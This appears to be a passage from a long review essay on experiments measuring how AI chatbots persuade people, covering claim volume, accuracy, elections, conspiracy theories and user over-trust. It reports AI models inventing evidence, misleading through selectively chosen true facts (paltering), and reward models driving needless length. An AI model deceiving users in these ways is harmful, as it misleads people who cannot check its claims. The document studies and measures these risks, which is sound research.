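One explanation for the falling accuracy is that a model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to use doubtful ones. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, offers this as a possibility that needs more research. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that with a large enough quota of facts "you eventually are going to run out of good ones".

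A separate experiment supports the idea, though it did not involve persuasion. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the length they requested. They split each answer into individual claims and looked for support in Wikipedia and then in Google results. In answers of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims had support, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. For other subjects, such as viruses and pieces of music, the supported share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

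Zhao and colleagues then compared three explanations:

- **Errors might spread.** If a model gets one fact wrong, it might build on the mistake. The researchers changed the first sentence of each biography to make it less accurate, for example by altering a birth date, and had the model continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%).
- **Long texts might be harder to continue accurately.** The amount of text already on the page made no difference to the accuracy of what the model wrote next.
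- **Reliable facts might run out.** Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several, as one would expect if it had used up what it knew best.

The third explanation is therefore the best supported for biographies, but the drop in accuracy there is too small to explain the drop in the political conversations. If a biography contains facts at a steady rate, about nine in ten of the facts after the first 100 words were still accurate. The March 2025 GPT-4o did far worse in the political conversations. Ten claims at 78% accuracy include about 8 accurate ones, and 25 claims at 62% include about 16, so by this rough estimate only about half of the 15 additional claims were accurate.

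A model arguing for one side may run out of facts sooner than one writing a biography, because it can use only facts that favour its side. The wording of the information prompt may also explain some of the errors. It told models to offer facts that users were unlikely to know and to cite specific studies, which steers them towards obscure material that they are more likely to get wrong. Running out of facts does not easily explain why GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more often than GPT-3.5, a much smaller model released more than two years earlier. A larger model should have more reliable facts to draw on. Asking one model for 5, 15 and 25 claims in favour of the same policy, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, would help to separate these explanations.

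The models in these experiments were among the most advanced in May 2025, but companies have since replaced them with much stronger ones. A newer model that knows more, or that looks up facts while it argues, could make 25 claims with fewer errors, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. The relationship between the number of claims and persuasion may change less, because it depends partly on how people respond to evidence.

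### A second test in three countries

On the same day in December 2025, *Nature* published a related study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. They tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates in real elections. In late summer 2024, over 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100, then talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured one of the two.

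The chatbots barely moved voters who already supported the candidate they argued for. They moved the other candidate's supporters by up to about four points, though published accounts disagree about which group moved most. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. Science News reports that a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters by almost four points, while a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters by 2.3. The effects were weaker a month later but had not disappeared.

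The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before those countries' 2025 elections, and the chatbots moved people about 10 points towards the candidate they had liked less. The largest shift was among 500 people who discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts, according to Scientific American. One plausible reason for the differences is that Americans had already made up their minds about Trump, and few people have firm views on psychedelics.

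These figures measure how warmly people felt about a candidate. In the American experiment, the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote.

Lin and colleagues' study supports two of Hackenburg and colleagues' findings. Chatbots persuaded people less when the researchers had them argue without evidence, which is consistent with the finding that adding facts makes them more persuasive. The chatbots also made inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates were less accurate than the others. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) single out this imbalance as a concern. Because of it, two parties could give a chatbot the same instructions to be truthful and still spread different amounts of misinformation.

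Unlike in the other study, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Chatbots can therefore persuade people who know that they are trying to, at least in an experiment. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much hiding this aim adds to the effect. They are also not fully independent, since Rand was a senior author of both.

Neither study explains why lists of facts work so well for chatbots when they so rarely work for human persuaders. The AI researcher Jillian Fisher told Science News that people may see humans as more fallible than machines. If so, 25 claims from a chatbot might persuade people who would not be persuaded by the same claims from a canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues disagree that facts rarely work for human persuaders. They cite experiments in which facts and evidence from humans also persuaded people, and suggest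 that a chatbot's advantage is how quickly it can produce them.

Checking claims one at a time also misses what a chatbot leaves out. Rand pointed out in a university press release on AIhub that arguments made entirely of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as the toll chatbot's 25 true claims might. These conversations could therefore mislead more people than the accuracy figures imply.

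### Why chatbots write long answers that nobody asked for

In both studies, someone told the chatbot to persuade. Ordinary chatbots have no such instruction, but their training can still lead them to give more information than people want, because it also uses reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives high scores to features that don't make answers better, the chatbot learns to produce those features too.

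Mistaking length for quality is common. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that people who rate answers may do this without realising it. In one set of training data that *RRM* (2024) examined, the preferred answer was the longer of the pair about 60% of the time, so a reward model could have matched those preferences equally often by always choosing the longer answer. Training can exaggerate this mild preference, because longer answers can earn the chatbot higher scores over thousands of attempts.

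In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) found that in three different settings, most of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. They then replaced the reward model with one that rewarded only length. Chatbots trained this way still gained most of the benefit that the full method had brought over models without it. Singhal and Xu traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which were easily influenced by length in the preference data.

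Some of this preference for length may be reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want more detail, and that a thorough answer with evidence is usually longer than a vague one. Some users ask for long answers. Removing the preference entirely would probably make chatbots less useful.

Raters can see that an answer is detailed much faster than they can check the details. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes that longer answers are more likely to contain inaccuracies, which raters may miss. Like the user of a persuasive chatbot, raters face more claims than they have time to check. If they reward the more detailed answer anyway, they train the chatbot to include claims they haven't checked.

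These studies of training date from 2023 to 2025. Developers have since tried many ways to correct the bias, but more recent tests suggest that they have not fully succeeded. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, which measures how much chatbots write when a short answer would be best. Newer and more capable models were not consistently briefer. Some gave almost minimal answers to simple factual questions but wrote far too much when a request was vague, or when a programmer needed a single line of code. Since these models were able to be brief, the pattern suggests that the extra length comes from post-training.

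Chatbots also add material when people tell them not to. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 1,024 questions that ask for only one kind of explanation, such as the economic reasons for the fall of Rome. On the simplest questions, GPT-5 gave 92.5% of the explanations it should have, but only 44% of the explanations it gave were ones the question asked for. The rest were correct but irrelevant, such as military reasons for Rome's fall. Kim and Kim call such answers "knowledge dumps".

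Researchers scored answers out of 100 on how well they covered what the question asked for and left out everything else. An answer that gave every available explanation would get 57.6. Models that answered from memory scored between 29.6 and 46.9. When the researchers supplied documents containing only the relevant facts, the answers became about 30% shorter but remained nearly as unfocused. Limiting the length of an answer may therefore do little to make it more relevant.

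Long answers are not always persuasive, and the padding in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop did buyers no significant harm. But much of what current chatbots add is factual, and factual claims made the political chatbots persuasive. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasion in everyday conversations where nobody had asked for it, such as requests for advice. They found that models used persuasive strategies in virtually all of these conversations and relied heavily on logic and quantitative evidence, except in conversations about mental health, where they appealed to emotion more often. People's replies on the same topics on Reddit used a different mix of strategies. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain both why chatbots persuade people and why people see them as objective.

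## Whether the volume of claims itself does the persuading

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the prompts that produced the most claims also tended to change people's minds the most. This correlation doesn't show that the claims caused the persuasion, since the same prompts also changed how the models argued. Within a conversation, persuasion can also increase the number of claims, because someone who is starting to agree with the chatbot may ask more questions and stay for more turns, each of which adds claims. To test whether the number of claims itself persuades people, researchers have to change that number while keeping everything else the same.

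Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, since retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They mainly compared AI with skilled human persuaders, but in one experiment they also made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a person.

### AI against trained human persuaders

The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or banning social media for under-16s, before and after a text conversation. A website matched them at random with an AI that argued for the position, a human who did the same, or, for the control group, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. Nobody told them whether their partner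 was a person. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of seven turns and 14 minutes. The AIs, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the 2025 information prompt, which tells a model to lead with facts and evidence.

The researchers tried to give the human persuaders a good chance. They recruited ordinary people from Prolific, the website that also supplied the participants. They then held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the top tenth. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The most persuasive people in each group won up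 to £1,000, except for the ordinary recruits, who could win £10.

| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruits | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

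Besides these averages, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none matched the AI. The most persuasive, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's.

Debaters received eight hours of coaching, during which they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener. They could also ask what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. Afterward, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

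### Slowing the AI to human speed

Before coaching, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Typing was part of the human handicap, since the debaters wrote about 34 words a minute and people speak at about 150. The AI's lead might be smaller in a spoken conversation, which these experiments did not test.

In the second experiment, some participants talked to an AI that had to keep to the debaters' pace. Its replies arrived after about 92 seconds and were about 51 words long. Models don't reliably hit a word count, so the researchers recalculated each day how long a message to ask for:

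target length = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, the formula would give (54 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 50 words, for the rest, which would bring the overall average back to 54.

The constraint cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

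These figures give a rough estimate of how much extra claims add to persuasion. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so a difference of 4.2 points works out at about 2.6 points per doubling. This is only an illustration, because it assumes the extra claims caused the whole difference and because two data points can't determine the shape of the curve. A straight line through the same two points gives 0.17 points per claim, a little over half the rate from the 2025 prompts. The choice of curve affects predictions of what a faster or wordier AI could do. At 74 claims, the further gain would be 2.6 points under the doubling rule and 6.2 under the straight line.

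### What else the constraint changed

The researchers changed the length of the messages, the delay and the number of claims together. Waiting a minute and a half for each short reply may bore people, which may make them pay less attention. Short messages also leave less room to explain a claim or answer an objection. Assuming both versions of the AI had seven turns, the constraint cut its words by about 83% but its claims by only 68%. The slower AI therefore made more claims per hundred words, by cutting explanation and courtesies.

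Participants' ratings of their conversation partner suggest that the constraint worked mainly by reducing information, which is how Hackenburg and colleagues read them. People rated the constrained AI about 11.8 points lower than the ordinary one on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by just over half as much, and they rated it 7.5 points more human. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, and someone whose mind has changed has a reason to call the arguments strong. Enjoyment also fell by more than six points, which is enough to have had some effect of its own.

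The researchers' other main evidence is a comparison across 13 conditions, each a group of human persuaders or a version of the AI. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between these conditions (R² = 0.89). The fit is very close, but it is based on only 13 averages, and anything else that rises with the number of claims would fit about as well. The fit was just as close among human persuaders alone, but the first two experiments had only four groups of them, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would fit that closely about one time in 18.

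The debaters' claim counts suggest a lower rate than 2.6 points per doubling. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so the debaters must have gone from about three claims to between four and five. The constrained AI made 12 claims and persuaded people no better. The unconstrained AI made about eight times as many claims as the coached debaters, or three doublings, and beat them by 4.1 points, which is about 1.4 points per doubling. At this rate, the lost claims would explain a little over half of the persuasiveness the AI lost under the constraint, and the delay and brevity could explain the rest. The debaters may also have had some other strength that made up for their few claims, such as a better sense of which point to press.

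Hackenburg and colleagues also analysed individual conversations and detected no advantage for AI over humans after adjusting for the number of claims. With the same number of claims, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI when the analysis excluded the constrained AI, and 1.4 points more persuasive when the analysis included it. Either difference could be due to chance. This supports the idea that claims explain much of the AI's lead, but the test is weak. Outside the constrained condition, the AI nearly always made many claims and the humans nearly always made few, so there was little data for separating the effect of being an AI from the effect of making more claims.

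A cleaner experiment would vary message length, delay and the number of claims separately. Some participants would get long messages after a delay, and others would get short messages at once. Two more groups would get messages of equal length, one with 12 claims and the other with 37.

### A shorter conversation about conspiracy theories

Another experiment shortened an AI's replies without slowing it down. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, such as that the moon landing was a hoax. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and rated their confidence in it out of 100. GPT-4 then argued against the theory over three messages. Participants' average confidence fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6.

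For one group, the researchers told the model to keep its replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive". It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Belief in this group fell by 13.8 points. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the researchers estimate that the short replies reduced belief by 2.7 points more than the long ones, with a 95% range from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more.

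The cut in claims was too small to settle whether more claims persuade more, although the result seems at first to contradict that idea. Going from 26.2 claims to 17.7 is a little over half of a halving on a logarithmic scale. That should have reduced persuasion by about 1.5 points at 2.6 points per doubling, which is at the edge of the range, or by 0.8 points at 1.4 points per doubling, which is well inside it. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points. Its result does make a very steep relationship between claims and persuasion unlikely, at least in conversations of this kind. A third group gave a similar result. When the researchers told the model to inform people rather than persuade them, it made about 33 claims per conversation, and belief fell by 11.6 points, about the same as with the usual 26.

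Removing the facts had a much larger effect. In another group, the model had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, so it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. Belief fell by only 3.8 points. These conversations averaged 829 words, 41% more than the short factual ones, but only 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other groups. So a large number of words does not persuade by itself. However, the prompt also ruled out reasoning and alternative explanations, so the result doesn't show what facts alone contribute.

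When the model had to be brief, it mostly kept its evidence and stopped trying to build rapport. Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on the right counterevidence rather than the volume of facts. In a second experiment, a single message written for the person had about 79% of the effect of a conversation.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with chatbots that varied in warmth and in how closely they tailored answers to the user's situation, also found no link between answer length and persuasion. But length changed as a by-product of these differences, so the analysis cannot isolate its effect. Length is also a poor proxy for the number of claims, as the fact-free conversations show.

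### Three reasons why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations for why the number of claims would matter, if it does. More claims may amount to more evidence. They may make it more likely that at least one will persuade a particular listener. Or listeners may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, regardless of what is on it.

The evidence explanation, which gives listeners the most credit, is that many claims persuade people because each one adds a reason to agree. For example, someone who hears that a road toll cut traffic in one city, reduced asthma in another and paid for buses in a third has more reason to support a toll than someone who hears only one of these things. If that is how the AI persuades, people are reasoning normally from what they have heard, and any harm comes from false claims or from facts the AI left out.

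If the AI instead has to find the right argument for each person, most of its claims will have no effect on any one listener. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being the one that changes a listener's mind. With 12 claims, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With 37 claims, it is 85%. Each further claim adds less, because the AI has probably already succeeded. An AI that knew the listener's reasons in advance could persuade them with far fewer claims. This may be why brevity reduced persuasion so little in the conspiracy experiment, where people had written down their reasons before the conversation started. But this explanation fits less well with the 2025 finding that personal details, including the person's own reasons, added very little to a chatbot's persuasiveness.

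Psychologists tested the third explanation, that the number of claims works as a cue, long before chatbots. In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo found that people who relied on simple rules of thumb agreed more with a message that had nine arguments than with one that had three. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, separated length from content. They had 120 students read an interview with someone who argued against protecting the environment. Every version contained three arguments. In some versions, the arguments were about twice as long, with more detail but essentially the same information.

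Among students who had been able to list few facts or experiences of their own about the environment, the longer version persuaded more than the short one, by 1.3 points on a 15-point scale when the arguments were strong and about 1.7 points when they were weak. Among students who could list many, length made almost no difference, and strong arguments persuaded more than weak ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the less informed group had just 39 students and the test of whether length affected the groups differently fell short of statistical significance. A 1987 experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, compared nine arguments with three and found no significant overall effect of number.

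In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points in the lower part of the knowledge range, 5.4 in the upper part). This fits the cue explanation, but the evidence explanation also predicts it, because people who know little have the most to learn from a list of facts.

The researchers also asked participants whether they felt their partner had lied to them. Their answers were almost uncorrelated with how inaccurate the partner's claims were (*r* = 0.05). Participants had plenty of inaccuracy to notice, because some models were more accurate than the human persuaders on average and others were far less accurate. The correlation might be weak partly because few people suspect a polite partner of lying. Still, if listeners can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, invented facts can persuade them in place of real ones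 under any of the three explanations.

Whether persuasion by volume counts as manipulation can depend on which explanation is right, because some definitions distinguish between responding to the claims themselves and responding only to how many there are. Researchers could test this by adding true but irrelevant claims to a message. Such claims add no evidence and are unlikely to contain the argument a listener needed, so if they made the message more persuasive, people would be responding to the number itself.

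All three may also operate at once, in different people or on different subjects. A long list may impress a voter who has never thought about the pension age, while a voter about to retire looks through it for the one point that affects them.

### From changing attitudes to changing actions

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Afterwards they could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4 pence and the AI by 17.2 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

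The researchers had told the AI to use facts about what a donation achieves, but the experiment had no slowed-down AI for comparison, so it doesn't show that the number of facts made the difference. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including six it had no instructions to use. The gap was largest for helping people plan when and how they would give.

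Other evidence suggests that facts are less important for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people in the UK to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the first of two experiments, the information prompt moved support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts. But it raised the share of people who signed by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the other prompts. In the second experiment, it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that combined all the strategies was the most effective, raising it by 23.7 points.

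The researchers also found that the models changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support a petition, but gained signatures mostly from people who did. Supporters who haven't signed may need prompting more than they need further reasons. If so, packing a conversation with claims can change people's views on an issue, but would do little to help a campaign collect signatures from its own supporters.

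### How long the change lasts

Participants in the contest with human persuaders were contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. In the 2025 experiments, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models and topics, but they suggest that most of the change from a single conversation fades within months. That change matters most when people act soon afterwards, for example by voting the same week.

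The decline may also indicate why the claims persuaded people. According to Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion, opinions that people reach by thinking through arguments last longer than opinions they form from a cue, such as the number of arguments. A loss of 85% would be expected if people relied on a cue, but people also forget facts and keep hearing from the other side. Comparing people who talked to the constrained AI with people who talked to the fast one would be more informative. If the extra claims worked mainly as a cue, the 4.2 points they seemed to add should have faded sooner than the rest of the effect.

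## Whether people can be misled as easily as they can be informed

If a chatbot can persuade people with a long list of claims, it matters whether this works as well for false positions as for true ones. True positions might be more persuasive, because they usually have more and better evidence behind them and strong arguments move people more than weak ones. A chatbot defending a falsehood would then soon run short of good material. But false positions might do at least as well, because a chatbot that lies can always invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

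*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested these expectations in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The experiments used conspiracy theories as a stand-in for false claims, which is reasonable for the theory that the moon landing was faked, but less so for some of the theories participants chose, such as that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

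### Arguing for and against the same theory

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each person an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The instructions were otherwise the same. The AI was to make the most compelling case it could, and it was allowed to make up evidence.

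The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had retrained to rarely refuse requests. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it, and the difference in size could easily be chance. In one conversation about the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, the model cited "classified documents" and laboratory tests that had found barium and aluminium in the air. The participant's confidence in the claim rose from 49 to 99. The conversations also shifted belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned.

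The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. It promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively. Belief rose 11.9 points when the model argued for a theory and fell 12.9 points when it argued against one.

The experiments had no control group, so these figures are changes between the start and end of a conversation. This probably matters little, because in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that belief fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to an AI about something else.

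Participants in the first experiment also liked the misleading AI better. They rated its arguments stronger (4.1 out of 5, against 3.8 for the debunking AI) and said it gave them more new information. They found it more collaborative and no more biased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but rose more after the misleading one (0.51 points on a seven-point scale, against 0.37). One likely reason is that people had chosen theories they half believed, so the debunking AI had to contradict them. Even so, people's impressions of the chatbot did not help them notice that it was misleading them.

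Debunking produced more of the largest changes, moving 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 8% for promotion, which more often produced small shifts. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. But part of the difference may come from the scale. People started at about 55 out of 100 on average, so more of them probably had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

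### Correcting people afterwards

The researchers could not leave people believing what the misleading AI had told them, so everyone who had talked to it read a notice that it might have used false information and had to show that they understood. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim.

After the correction, people believed the theory less than they had at the start, by 5.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, so false beliefs that an AI has just created are not especially hard to correct. But belief fell by 12 or 13 points among people who talked only to the debunking AI. People who were misled and then corrected were left more inclined to believe the theory than people who were told the truth in the first place, although the two conversations differed in other ways too.

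The correction also came under ideal conditions. It followed within minutes, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and included an admission that the first AI had misled them. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get any of this. They would have to suspect a problem themselves and go looking for the other side.

### Requiring the AI to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, the researchers tried a simple safeguard, a truth constraint. They removed the permission to invent evidence from the standard GPT-4o's instructions and told the model it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments", but still instructed it to persuade people.

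To see whether it obeyed, they had one AI model extract the claims from each conversation and another, with web search, score them from 0 (false) to 100 (true). They checked 95,707 claims from the first three experiments, about 40 per conversation.

| Experiment | Change in belief, AI arguing for | Change in belief, AI arguing against | Average accuracy score (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrained GPT-4o | +13.6 | −12.1 | 70 / 79 |
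| 2. Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 / 89 |
| 3. Standard GPT-4o with truth constraint | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 / 91 |

A claim counted as false if it scored below 40. In the first experiment, 19.7% of claims were false when the AI argued for a theory and 10% when it argued against one. Under the truth constraint, false claims fell to 5.9% of the total. An AI that made 15 claims would make about three false ones at the 19.7% rate and about one at the 5.9% rate.

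The constraint cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds compared with the first experiment and by 60% compared with the second, while debunking worked nearly as well as before. The AI wrote about 1,250 words per conversation with or without the constraint, so the smaller rise in belief was not due to it writing less.

Some of the protection came from the AI not really promoting the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these, it often began by arguing for the theory, brought in accurate facts, and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which implies a rise of about 8 points in the rest. When only conversations in which the AI would follow its instructions were compared, promotion was still weaker than debunking, but by just 3.2 points.

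The third experiment used a separate group of people, who were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. This age difference is unlikely to explain the result, because debunking affected both groups about equally. The researchers also had not registered the third experiment's analysis in advance.

The effect of the constraint seems to conflict with the 2025 political experiments, in which letting a model fabricate evidence did not make it more persuasive. But that model rarely did so, and the topics also differed. Many true statements can be made for and against a carbon target, but far fewer support the claim that the moon landing was faked, so a rule against falsehoods should restrict that claim's defender more. If that is right, a truth constraint protects people most against plainly false claims and least on contested questions where each side has real evidence.

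### What an AI can do with selected truths

An AI restricted to true statements can still mislead people by choosing which ones to make. For example, an AI arguing that the CIA killed President Kennedy could point out that the agency withheld information from the official inquiry and that the government kept files secret for decades. Both statements are true, but neither shows that the CIA killed him. Costello and colleagues conclude that the constrained AI misled people by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out their context, and putting them side by side to imply something false. Liang and colleagues measured the same tactic, paltering, in their simulated shop.

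Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, was persuasive. In the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, its promotion of a theory raised belief by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. The first figure is almost the same as the average for all conversations in that experiment. But the theories that an AI can defend most accurately are probably the ones with the most truth in them, which may be why these conversations were persuasive.

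Paltering may be hard to train out of models. Prompting a model to reason step by step before answering usually improves its answers, but Liang and colleagues found that it made paltering more common.

### Refusals and sharing

The fourth experiment again used the original instructions, which allowed inventing evidence, and tested four leading models from different companies: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. GPT-5.2 refused to promote conspiracy theories, although OpenAI's older GPT-4o had done so. GPT-5.2 refused even though it can be persuasive on this subject. When Costello and colleagues had it argue against conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts*, it lowered belief by 14.6 points. A developer can therefore make a model that debunks these theories but won't promote them. That protects the model's own users, but a determined propagandist can still use a different model,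 or one that someone has retrained not to refuse.

The newer models also wrote more than three times as much as the model in the first experiment, averaging about 2,580 words per conversation, while participants wrote about 120. The median conversation lasted 9.6 minutes, so a person would have had to read about 270 words a minute to finish everything, which is faster than most adults read. Participants also had to type their own messages in that time, so they could not have checked many of the claims.

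Before and after the conversation, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to publish it. Promotion and debunking did not affect sharing equally. An AI that is equally good at changing beliefs in both directions can therefore still shift the balance of true and false claims that reaches other people.

### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

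Each of these participants interacted with the AI only once. People who use the same chatbot every day might learn how far to trust it, which would limit the harm from a misleading one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments.

Participants answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5. It was right about all of the first four questions for some people and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

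| Participants' position on the fifth question | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, and told the correct answer after each earlier question | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, and never told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right, and told | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right, and never told | 38% | 48% |

People adjusted their trust when they learned the correct answers. Without those answers, they trusted an advisor that had always been wrong as much as one that had always been right (the gap in the last row could be chance). Trust was also high from the first conversation, so people relied on the advisor before it had a good track record and stopped only when they had proof of its mistakes.

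In the first experiment, people who had seen the advisor get four questions wrong in a row rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still took its word on the fifth. They also thought honest mistakes and instructions to mislead them were about equally likely explanations for the wrong answers, although the advisor had been instructed to mislead them.

People were more sceptical in an earlier study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), which paid them for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Although nobody told them which answers were right, people followed the AI's advice less often after they had stuck to a correct answer against it (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). Either the payment or the warning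 that their partner "may or may not be helpful" could have made them more alert. Jones and colleagues also warned people that the advisor might be wrong, but didn't pay them for accuracy.

Outside an experiment, people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and few are reliably told soon afterwards whether the answer was right. Advice about a diet or a career may take years to prove wrong, and a claim about a historical plot may never be settled. The groups that received no feedback therefore better represent everyday use, at least for questions like these. People might trust a chatbot less on politics, where they start with firmer loyalties.

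### When truth has an advantage

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. With Claude arguing for the right answers they got 82.4%, and with it arguing for the wrong ones 55.1%. By a rough count, honest persuasion corrected about four in ten of the answers people would have got wrong, while deception spoiled about two in ten of those they would have got right. Deception still changed the score by more, 15 points compared with 12, because people alone got about 70 in every 100 questions right, so there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

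Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments and found a similar advantage, but only for some people. AI advisors persuaded people 81% of the time when they argued for the truth and 71% when they argued for a falsehood. The gap was about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

The gap appeared because people who were confident and right became harder to persuade. Confidence had much less effect on people who were wrong, so it seems to protect people mainly when they know something that supports it. In the third experiment, the advantage also disappeared when the advisor only stated an answer without arguing for it. Conversation may help truth by giving knowledgeable people arguments they can find fault with.

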